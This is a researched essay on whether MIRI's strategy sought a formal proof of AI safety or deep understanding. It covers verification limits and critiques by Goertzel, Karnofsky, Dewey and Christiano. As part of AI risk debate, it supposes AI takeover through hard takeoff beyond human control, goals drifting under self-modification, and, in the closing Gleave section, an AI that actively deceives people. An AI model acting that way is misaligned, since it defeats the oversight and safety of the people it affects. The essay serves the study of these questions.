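# Did MIRI seek provably safe AI? The dispute over proof and understanding in its strategy

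## MIRI, Friendly AI and what "provably safe" can mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Outsiders have long described its plan as requiring a mathematical proof that such an AI is safe before anyone switches it on. MIRI's staff call that a misreading and say they wanted to understand how such systems reason, with proofs as one tool for doing so. "Provably safe" and "provably Friendly" can each mean several things, so a good part of the disagreement is about what exactly would be proved about an AI.

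### The institute and the people who speak for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI or SI in older texts). Its first purpose was to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to worry that a very capable AI could endanger everyone, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and wanted to avoid confusion between the two names. The same announcement described a move to "a singular focus on research" after the institute had passed its work on teaching rationality to a separate group.

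Besides Yudkowsky, three people matter for the dispute. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He oversaw the turn from public outreach to mathematics. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, took over in June 2015, as he wrote in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger was research communications manager when MIRI (2016) took questions on the same forum. A founder's 2008 blog post and an executive director's 2016 reply to a donor are different sorts of evidence about strategy, because they were written years apart and for different readers. Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, so the dispute is mostly about what it was trying to do before then.

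### Friendly AI

For more than its first decade, the institute called its goal Friendly AI, with a capital F to mark a technical term. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined it as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behavior, and Yudkowsky wrote that it implied no particular internal solution, such as copying the human instincts for friendship. However, a solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since either would stop working once the AI had improved far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

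Saying which behavior counts as Friendly is harder. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where whether to drive on the left or the right is a bitter political issue. Both parties want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller should send cars down whichever side is in fact safer, and its programmers need not know which side that is when they build it. Friendliness therefore has to lie in what the AI aims at and how it judges new situations, which are much harder to write down than a list of approved actions.

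The institute later put more weight on a further requirement, that an AI's good motives should survive self-modification (rewriting its own code or building a successor). Proof is relevant mainly to this requirement.

### What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification means proving that a program or design meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Each step of a formal proof follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* for users of the proof software Coq, works through the small example of a program that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order.

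The program has two parts. *Insert* takes a number and a list already in order, finds the first entry at least as large as the number, and puts the number just before it. *Sort* takes any list, sets the first number aside, sorts the rest the same way, and then inserts the first number into the result. Given 3, 1, 2, it inserts 1 into the one-entry list 2 to get 1, 2, and then inserts 3 to get 1, 2, 3.

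In words, the specification is that for every list L, sort(L) is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of L. Both requirements are needed to rule out useless programs. One that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

The proof first shows that *insert* keeps an ordered list in order. If the new number is no larger than the first entry, it goes in front and the order holds. If it is larger, the first entry stays where it is and the same argument applies to the rest of the list. An empty list is already in order, and if *sort* works on every list of n numbers, it works on every list of n + 1, because it only inserts the extra number into a list that is already in order. A similar argument shows that no entry gets lost or duplicated. The theorem therefore covers all of the infinitely many possible lists,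 while a test run covers only one.

All of this shows that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the programmer had in mind. Software Foundations says no proof can show that, quoting the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Instead, the textbook defines "in order" a second way, comparing every pair of entries rather than only neighbors, and proves the two definitions equivalent. That builds confidence in the specification and is enough to settle most doubts about sorting, but nobody has even one agreed formal definition of "benefits humanity" to start from.

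The mathematical model can also differ from the physical machine. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch 2006) describes a search program that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct, and then tested, in a well-known programming book. To find the middle of a stretch of a list, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. This always works with ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1. On a list of about a billion entries, the sum can pass that limit and turn negative, which crashes the program. The error went unnoticed for two decades. The version that Bloch wrote for Java's own library contained the same mistake, which remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

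Engineers who verify real systems try to write such assumptions down. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof that covers its C code and, on some processors, the binary. *What the Proofs Assume* includes the assumptions that the hardware works as modelled and that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the hardware assumption fails and the proof no longer guarantees how the kernel will behave. The list is still useful, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

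AI is making it much easier to write a program and prove that it meets a specification. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and that AI systems asked to write verified code succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Someone still has to choose the specification and say how the formal model matches the world.

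### Three claims under one phrase

In its most ambitious sense, "provably safe" means there is a proof that the AI's effects on the world will be good (an *outcome theorem*). "Provably Friendly" literally means this too, because Friendliness in Yudkowsky's 2001 sense describes how the AI behaves. The theorem would need a formal definition of good effects and a formal model of the world in which the AI acts, including the people in it.

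The physicist Max Tegmark, whose program is separate from MIRI's, comes closest to proposing a full outcome theorem. In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asks for proof that the laws of physics rule out harms such as the theft of nuclear launch codes or the design of a pandemic. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check the proof. This still falls short of a full outcome theorem, since an AI that cannot start a nuclear war may still do a great deal of damage in other ways.

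An *internal theorem* makes a more modest claim, about some property of the AI's own workings. MIRI's recurring example is that the AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself. Proof is attractive here because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance p of corrupting the goals. The chance that they survive n rewrites is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Testing each new version can reduce p, but the risk still accumulates. A valid proof that every permitted rewrite preserves the goals would remove this accumulation, though doubts about the axioms, the specification and the hardware would remain.

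Such a theorem does not show whether the goals are good. A member of the public raised this with MIRI in the 2016 question session, saying that one could be sure an AI built to make paperclips would still be making them after a billion generations of self-improvement, and still not know which goal to give it. Turning an internal theorem into an outcome theorem would require adding that the goals are good, that the AI is competent to pursue them, and that its picture of the world is accurate enough. At least the first of these is partly a philosophical question.

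People also use "provable" loosely for *mathematical design*, in which researchers use mathematics to design a system but don't prove a theorem about its safety. They may still prove other things. For example, one reply in the 2016 session mentioned proving that a proposal has a flaw, as a way to rule out bad ideas. Similarly, an engineer's load equations guide the design of a bridge without proving that it will stand.

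### Necessary and sufficient

Whichever theorem someone has in mind, they might consider a proof of it *sufficient* for safety, *necessary* for it, or both. Calling proof sufficient means that an AI with the right proof will be safe. Calling it necessary means that an AI without one will not be safe, or at least that nobody should run it. Neither claim implies the other. A pilot's license is necessary for flying an airliner but not sufficient, and someone could believe that a proof would guarantee safety while thinking that there are other ways to achieve it.

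Much of the argument over MIRI confuses whether proof is sufficient for safety with whether it is necessary. Bentley's search program and seL4's list of assumptions count against sufficiency, since in each case the proof holds but the machine may still fail. They don't show that one could safely do without the proof. MIRI itself disclaimed sufficiency in the title of an October 2013 post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. So a quotation in which someone at MIRI denies that proofs give certainty does not, on its own, show that MIRI thought proofs optional. It also matters which theorem a writer thinks is necessary, since someone could consistently regard an outcome theorem as out of reach and an internal theorem about goals as indispensable.

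### The two readings

On the *proof reading*, MIRI's strategy depended on formally proving an AI safe. The strategy fails if nobody can produce such a proof, or if the proof would come too late to affect the AI that people build. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, were among the first to criticize the institute with a "provably Friendly" AI in mind.

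On the *understanding reading*, MIRI wanted to understand how very capable AI systems work, and proofs were a means to that understanding or a by-product of it. The strategy could then succeed without any theorem about a finished AI, if its builders knew why it reasoned and acted as it did. Soares took this view when MIRI (2016) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that "we're not really researching 'provable AI'".

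Which objections count against MIRI's strategy depends on whether it needed proof or understanding. In 2015 Yoav Hollander, a pioneer of chip verification, responded to Yudkowsky's 2008 suggestion that Friendly AI researchers follow the example of engineers who prove computer chips valid. According to *MIRIx Israel Meeting Summary*, an account of a local discussion group, Hollander saw strong limits on formal verification at every level, from the smallest arithmetic component of a chip to an entire airport, and thought that even floating-point division can barely be proven. A more recent talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a proof of safety relative to a world model and a specification moves the problem into the model and the specification, and that the effort might be better spent thinking directly about what could go wrong. Both objections are serious for Tegmark and Omohundro,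 whose case rests on proof, but they defeat MIRI's strategy only if it needed proof too. If it needed understanding, a critic has to show something else, for instance that the understanding is unattainable, unnecessary, or would arrive too late.

The choice between the proof and understanding readings also affects how to interpret MIRI's doubts about *prosaic alignment*, which is work on aligning AI built with present machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Such systems are large neural networks that acquire their behavior through training, so no programmer writes out their reasoning. On the proof reading, MIRI's concern is that a trained network offers little to state a theorem about. On the understanding reading, its concern is that the builders do not know how the network produces its behavior, so a researcher who learned to read a network's inner workings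 would address that concern directly, even without proving a theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro want the theorem too, and propose to distill the findings of such research into formal representations that can be reasoned about.

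## The first critics: Goertzel and Karnofsky on "provably Friendly" AI

Doubts about proving an AI Friendly go back at least to September 2006, when the AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published the blog post *Unprovability of Friendly AI* (cited in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). According to *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* (2016), by the blogger Artir, Legg thought he had a sketch of an impossibility proof, but it turned out not to be solid. Fuller criticisms followed in 2010 and 2012, from two people who had dealt with the institute directly. Both understood its plan to depend on a formal argument that the AI was safe, made before anyone ran it.

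### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Ben Goertzel's company Novamente together funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that humans can. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a time, though OpenCog was the only research he directed, and he stayed on as an adviser after the institute dropped the project. When he blogged about his AGI work in October 2010, readers influenced by the institute posted many warnings in the comments. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no formal tie to the institute, but others sent him similar messages.

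Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, set out the belief behind these warnings. The Scary Idea is that people who make progress on advanced AGI, but have no design for a "provably non-dangerous" one or a close equivalent, will very probably bring about "an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this. He therefore put one together from conversations and online material, in his own words:

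1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. It might ignore them, or use the molecules in their bodies for something else.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. Giving an AGI roughly human values may not be good enough, because they are likely to change quickly into something with little respect for the originals.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the AGI improves itself again and again, becomes vastly more intelligent, and leaves humans little hope of stopping it.
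4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a "provably Friendly" design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense given the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages destroying other minds. He disagreed more with the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. On the fourth premise, he had no strong sense of how an AGI that seemed friendly but wasn't provably so would turn out, but he expected to learn which features mattered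 by experimenting with early AGIs.

Only the fourth premise of this argument mentions proof, and Goertzel complained that people rarely clarified what "provably" meant. He guessed that it meant the AGI's safety would follow from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He then asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute itself. seL4's developers offer a similar guarantee for their microkernel, but they publish their assumptions and let users judge them.

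Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI, for three reasons. First, a proof about a physical machine depends on the current laws of physics, and a revision of those laws might make the proof irrelevant. Second, even if someone proved that a certain kind of system always achieves goal G, they might be unable to use the result, because nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise G. Third, he suspected that a highly intelligent system on affordable hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals through repeated self-modification, and he considered it closer to provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

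He proposed instead building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further or pause.

### What readers made of it

Readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. One reader had never had the impression that Yudkowsky's goal was a "provably Friendly AI" in the mathematical sense. On this reader's account, Yudkowsky wanted to put off building an AI until people understood enough about morality and human values, and cared about proofs mainly as a way to preserve an AI's values when it modifies itself. The reader compared two ways of fixing a bug in a large, badly written program. A programmer can patch the line that seems responsible until the symptom disappears, or can learn how the program works and find the conceptual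 mistake behind the bug. The second way takes longer but is less likely to create new bugs elsewhere. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking for that kind of understanding, and Goertzel had described it as "proving correctness", a much stronger demand.

Someone answered by quoting Yudkowsky's call for "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". The first reader replied that this was what they had meant. The AI would prove to itself that a change to its code preserved its values, and its designers would not have to prove that the AI was harmless. This is nearly the full understanding reading, six years before Soares told the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI wasn't really researching provable AI. The reply addresses Goertzel's phrase "provably non-dangerous", which sounds like a theorem about outcomes. It doesn't resolve his third doubt about feasibility, which concerned a theorem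 about the AI's own goals, that an AGI would never stray far from its initial goal.

One reader found Goertzel's account of the institute's argument completely in line with what they had been reading on LessWrong, and asked whether anyone had shown that Friendliness was provable. Another LessWrong reader wrote that building a self-improving AI without a mathematical proof of Friendliness was "betting the fate of this world on a hunch". A third, in the thread on Goertzel's essay, wrote that there was a continuous spectrum between hoping for the best and waiting for a formal proof. This reader wanted AI researchers to move toward proof, but thought a complete one infeasible because nobody had managed one for anything nearly so complex, and the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program.

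Another reader took "No AGI until we have a proof" as the slogan of one imaginary project and argued that a different project would be safer. The second project would build AGIs but keep them from improving themselves until it had a proven Friendly design, and might use them to help find the proof. This would give it a better chance of staying a year or so ahead of reckless competitors. So even close readers of Yudkowsky disagreed about whether he was asking for a proof, and about whether waiting for one was wise. If Goertzel misread the institute, it was an easy mistake. *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, repeated his definition and premises without the correction.

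Goertzel returned to the subject in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. He stood by the essay in March 2012 but reworded the Scary Idea to say that an AGI will almost certainly kill everyone unless its builders work from "a rigorous theory of Friendliness". This version no longer demands proof. Yet in the same exchange he still listed the viability of "some sort of provably Friendly AI" among the institute's characteristic positions. He also complained that nobody there had written up a clear argument for the Scary Idea, even a non-mathematical one. Muehlhauser had the same complaint about the institute's major positions, and said he was writing papers on the basics as fast as he could.

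By the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel thought the institute's staff had a strong intuition that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, but that their argument supported only the weaker claim that it "might plausibly" do so. He admitted that his own confidence in OpenCog also went beyond what he could show. However, he thought a rough intuition was often enough reason to start a project, while stopping other people's work required a much stronger case.

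Replacing "provably Friendly" in the fourth premise with "based on a rigorous theory of Friendliness" leaves the argument intact, along with Goertzel's replies about robust values and gradual progress. Only some of his doubts about feasibility depend on there being a theorem. He mainly objected to the claim that people must have the theory before they build the machine, which someone who wants understanding without proof can also make.

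### Karnofsky's first objection

Holden Karnofsky evaluated charities for GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to assess the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published on May 11, 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. Muehlhauser had read a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet addressed by the institute in clear writing.

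In the first of his three main objections, Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built an AGI far more intelligent than any human and produced a formal argument that the AGI's utility function (the quantity it tries to maximize) was Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Even then, Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching on the AGI would lead to an outcome essentially as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

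He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He illustrated his thinking with a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography. The comment appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a post that gave the objection its own discussion thread. Wei Dai feared that researchers would show a design to be safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that "the formalization of the notion of 'safety' used by the proof is wrong". Both errors are common in cryptographers' proofs of security, even after decades of research into how to do them. Wei Dai expected proofs of Friendliness to be harder and more error-prone, and he thought researchers would not have decades to refine them.

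A security proof in cryptography typically begins with a formal description of what an attacker can see and do, then shows that no such attacker can break the scheme without also solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. Every step of the proof may be valid and the scheme can still fail if the description leaves out something a real attacker can observe. One LessWrong reader gave the example of time. A proof may treat encryption as an abstract operation with no duration, but a real processor takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the delays can work out the key.

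Karnofsky thought the comment understated the danger. A formalization of safety can fail to capture the values the programmers have in mind. It can also capture them perfectly and still lead to catastrophe, because those values have consequences nobody foresaw. Even if the utility function is fine, the AGI's model of the world may have a flaw, perhaps in how it matches observations to predictions, that shows up only after the AGI has substantially changed its surroundings. By the institute's own arguments, a small error in any of these would probably be enough for disaster.

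A rough calculation shows how pessimistic the 90% figure is. Suppose that the proof, the formalization, the values and the world model must all be right, and that these four conditions are independent and equally likely to hold. The overall chance of success is then below 10% only if each condition has less than about a 56% chance. This seems low for an argument that 100 outstanding experts have checked. With ten such conditions, however, the overall chance falls below 10% even if each has a 79% chance, and Karnofsky did expect kinds of failure he hadn't thought of.

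Karnofsky also based the figure on a more general view that complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops. He argued that switching on an all-powerful AGI because of an argument would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without first testing it by experiment. He preferred "tool AI", which would display its conclusions for people to consider instead of acting on them.

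Some commenters in the *Objection 1* thread agreed that Friendliness was hard but argued that not trying would be worse, since an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. Another asked who had ever advised against testing. Another agreed with the suggestion that the easiest way to build an evil AI might be to try to build a Friendly one and make a sign error, so that it pursues the opposite of what people want.

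Karnofsky objects to the idea that a proof would be sufficient for safety, and his objection applies whether or not the institute thought proof was necessary. Little of it depends on the safety argument being formal. If the institute had a deep but untested understanding of its AGI, endorsed by the same 100 experts, Karnofsky's point about feedback would still apply. Researchers who had developed their understanding through experiments on weaker systems would have a better answer, though the last step to a far more powerful system would still be a risk.

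### "Proving the right thing"

Yudkowsky's reply later in 2012 was mostly about tool AI, but it addressed the 90% figure near the end. He wondered whether Karnofsky had in mind a common straw man, in which Friendly AI researchers put all their work into a carefully checked proof that turns out to be no more relevant than a proof that the processor does arithmetic correctly. In Yudkowsky's account, the critic then tells him that life is full of uncertainty and that he can't escape it by using mathematics. He called this a "caricature" and suspected that Goertzel had invented it, though he wasn't sure.

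Goertzel's remarks about aliens and future physics do sound like this, but his point about goal G does not, because it concerns whether anyone can state the right thing to prove. Yudkowsky himself located most of the difficulty there. The title of Legg's 2006 post shows that, four years before Goertzel's essay, people were already arguing about whether Friendliness was provable, though it doesn't show that Legg accused anyone of fleeing from uncertainty.

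Yudkowsky then explained that he wanted a proof that the AI's self-modification was stable. Such a proof would not guarantee safety, but with it the AI might work, whereas with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". The burden of safety, he wrote, is "carried mostly by proving the right thing". If Karnofsky was imagining people who felt safe because they had a proof, he added, then 90% was too low, because most goals that look plausible at first glance and can be proved stable "will also kill you".

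Yudkowsky's reply corrects a misconception about the institute, but it barely answers Karnofsky, who had already allowed for proving the wrong thing. Two of his failure modes were a formalization that misses the intended values and intended values that turn out to be catastrophic. When Yudkowsky says that safety depends mostly on choosing the right theorem, he agrees with Karnofsky about where the danger lies. The reply even makes the institute's position look more difficult in one respect. Karnofsky had granted it a formal argument that the goals were Friendly, while the proof Yudkowsky described was only an internal theorem about whether the goals survived self-modification.

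Yudkowsky's better argument was against Karnofsky's figure of 90%. He asked how Karnofsky, if he had taken into account a great effort to choose the right theorem and the institute's ideas for having the AI detect errors in its own goals, could know in advance that all those sane, intelligent people would miss something. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so the pitfalls in getting human wishes right are deep and subtle but limited in number. Since Karnofsky had said that he had no tight argument, this is a fair reason to doubt that the figure should be as high as 90%, though not a reason to think that the true figure is low.

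Yudkowsky added that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for guessing wrong. But Karnofsky's main objection was about that penalty. If researchers could learn from harmless mistakes for two centuries, they would have the feedback loops that he said the plan lacked.

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky framed the remaining disagreement as one about how people develop software. He found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach from ordinary programs, but did not see why the differences should favor "proving safety/usefulness before running" over the tool approach. He asked for existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed and something closer to proof in advance had been necessary. One reader offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, but noted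 that developers of such systems do run pieces of code in isolation, and only avoid running the whole system until they have tested the components extensively. Since these developers also rely on tests, the contrast is milder than the one Karnofsky had drawn. The examples leave open how much anyone could learn from testing the parts of an AGI separately.

### The phrase by 2013 and after

People continued to discuss the institute's plan in terms of proof after Yudkowsky's correction. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 LessWrong post, referred to "SI's future friendliness proof" as something the institute would one day produce, and warned that the proof might be wrong. The post based this warning on logical uncertainty, a subject Yudkowsky had written a lot about. This is the idea that one should assign probabilities even to purely mathematical claims, because one's reasoning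 about them may contain mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted this mainly so that an AI could reason about itself, but it applies equally to a proof that the AI is Friendly.

The post also argued that any real AGI based on the institute's theories would have to stray far from its "mathematically perfected origins", so a theorem about the ideal version might not hold for the real one. Its example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which would need unlimited computing power. Researchers who hoped to scale AIXI down to something practical had so far implemented only toy systems.

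Three years later Artir was still arguing against the same idea, and gave as a "core claim" that nobody would be able to design a provably Friendly AI. Posts like these suggest that many people assumed the institute was after a proof, but they are weak evidence of what its researchers intended. A commenter who knew some of MIRI's papers questioned the assumption. The commenter was quite sure that their laptop would not burst into flames, though nobody had proved it safe, and thought that similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. Artir agreed that proof might be unnecessary, since engineers make bridges reliable by designing them for perhaps one and a half times the expected load. But Artir thought it would be harder to find such a safety margin for a machine that might decide to change its own goals.

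## How researchers working on machine-learning systems described MIRI

From the mid-2010s, some of MIRI's most careful critics were alignment researchers who agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most worked on machine learning, and several had talked at length with MIRI's staff. They argued less about whether anyone could prove an AI safe than about whether MIRI's theories would apply to the AI people were going to build.

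### Christiano on prosaic alignment and self-trust

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, coined the term "prosaic alignment". His premise was that people might build AGI without discovering any "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", a phrase that AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* quotes as the definition. In that case, researchers already have early versions of what they need to align, so they can test a proposal on an existing system and improve it. Such proposals include preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices, and debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Christiano thought AGI was likely enough to arrive this way that the possibility deserved attention, and he expected much of the work to carry over if AGI turned out differently.

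In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people could solve AI safety on paper in advance. He disagreed with MIRI about difficulty, expecting AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did. One argument for pessimism, similar to the first premise in Goertzel's list, is that safe programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Christiano gave this argument limited weight because intelligent programs are also a tiny fraction, and engineers still expect to build one.

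Christiano came closest to discussing proof in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. He considered stable self-improvement a primary focus of MIRI's work. The problem is to build an agent that will rewrite its own code where that helps and will still, "with very high probability", have its original goal afterwards. Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky in 2012 that he wanted a proof of roughly this property, but Christiano specified only a very high probability.

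An AI that acts only on what it can prove has trouble trusting itself. Before building a successor that works the same way, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the AI would be proving that its own proofs are reliable, which a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot do. In Christiano's phrase, an agent cannot formally believe that "anything that I believe is true". Taken strictly, this means the agent has no reason even to value its own continued existence, because it cannot be sure that its later decisions will be sound.

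Christiano agreed that this raised open philosophical questions, but was not convinced it was especially important for AI safety. People have no proof that their own reasoning is sound, yet they make plans that depend on decisions they will take next year. Christiano thought a human-level reasoner would handle self-modification correctly as a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. He concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem anyway on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could probably leave it to the AI.

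"Probably sound" may be good enough even over many rewrites, because the risk per rewrite can fall if each version of an improving AI is better than the last at checking its successor. If the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many rewrites follow. The riskiest step is then the first handover, because a human-level AI whose goals are already slightly wrong may not try to correct them.

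Christiano seems to have relied on later systems being more capable of solving the problem. Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2019 interview in *Alignment Newsletter #80* (2020), wrote that Christiano only wanted the next generation of AI systems to start from a position no worse than humanity's today, since those systems would know more and be more intelligent. MIRI also wanted to ensure that an AI would build its own successors well. Shah added that MIRI had previously defined an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes when run. Proving that an AI was aligned in that sense would mean proving that running it produces good outcomes, but the definition did not itself require a proof. Shah thought the main disagreement was over trial and error. Machine-learning researchers expected to try many things until something worked, while MIRI expected that approach to produce only solutions that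 "appear to work".

### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published a long assessment of MIRI's theoretical research. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky had helped to found. The assessment covered "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its research on how an AI should reason and make decisions. Topics included how an AI should think about a world that contains itself, how it should choose when other agents can predict its choices, how it should reason about mathematical facts it lacks the time to work out, and how it can trust a successor with more computing power.

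Dewey understood the aim as "a full and principled description" of how an AI with a goal could think and choose its actions, leaving efficiency aside. He suggested that the result might look like an expanded version of AIXI. Ideally, the research would also explain rigorously why no other description is satisfactory. Such a description would specify how an ideal reasoner works, but it would not prove that any particular machine is safe or settle which goal to give it.

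Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but did not find the results very persuasive or very faithful to MIRI's views. Dewey therefore fell back on a simpler argument, worded by himself and Karnofsky. Its premises are that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that, for many plausible systems, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough. A further premise is that designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason don't really know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes, when even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. The conclusion is that designers should understand the system deeply, starting with a description of how it should reason and make decisions.

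This argument does not involve proof. In 2012 Karnofsky imagined the institute switching on an AGI because of a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. Five years later he helped to state the case for MIRI's research in terms of fundamental understanding. Dewey had been talking with MIRI's researchers for about five years, and MIRI's staff had commented on a draft. His description is therefore good evidence of how MIRI explained itself by then, but weaker evidence of what the institute wanted in 2008.

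The argument still includes a strong claim about what is necessary. As Dewey understood it, at least Soares and Yudkowsky believed that an advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm unless researchers made significant progress on many of these problems. They thought another approach might make the research unnecessary, but knew of none. Goertzel's reworded Scary Idea, in which builders need "a rigorous theory of Friendliness", has much the same structure.

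Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of its workings that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs might in theory be described as an approximation of an ideal reasoner, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

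Dewey also took other researchers' lack of interest as evidence against MIRI's research. The year before, Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Their reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other technical work. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unfamiliar style and position outside academia had put the reviewers off. He thought this was roughly why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance. But the reviewers generally described the five papers accurately, and some found parts novel and impressive, so he doubted that poor communication explained their verdict.

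Dewey thought it would be better to train an AI directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he based largely on Christiano's writing. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He thought a mature version of MIRI's research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives.

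These objections apply equally to a theory that MIRI wanted only for insight. A leading skeptic could therefore criticize MIRI's work in detail without assuming that it sought a proof of safety.

Soares called Dewey's argument a decent summary, with one change. He was less worried about minor mistakes than about early choices that look small but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how to store text in the C programming language, which still causes security holes. He also wrote that AGI code need not be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe in order to be worth running". This rules out a requirement to verify the whole finished system, but it leaves room for the kind of theorems about idealized reasoners Dewey was assessing.

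### Gleave's "caricature" and how it traveled

Adam Gleave's description came closer to the view that MIRI sought provably safe AI. Gleave, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, said in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) that AI safety might turn out to be more or less difficult. He imagined one possible world in which any AI "not designed from mathematical principles is just going to be unsafe". In this world, the AI has failure modes that nobody has considered and that arise only once it is smart enough to hurt people, and it actively tries to deceive them.

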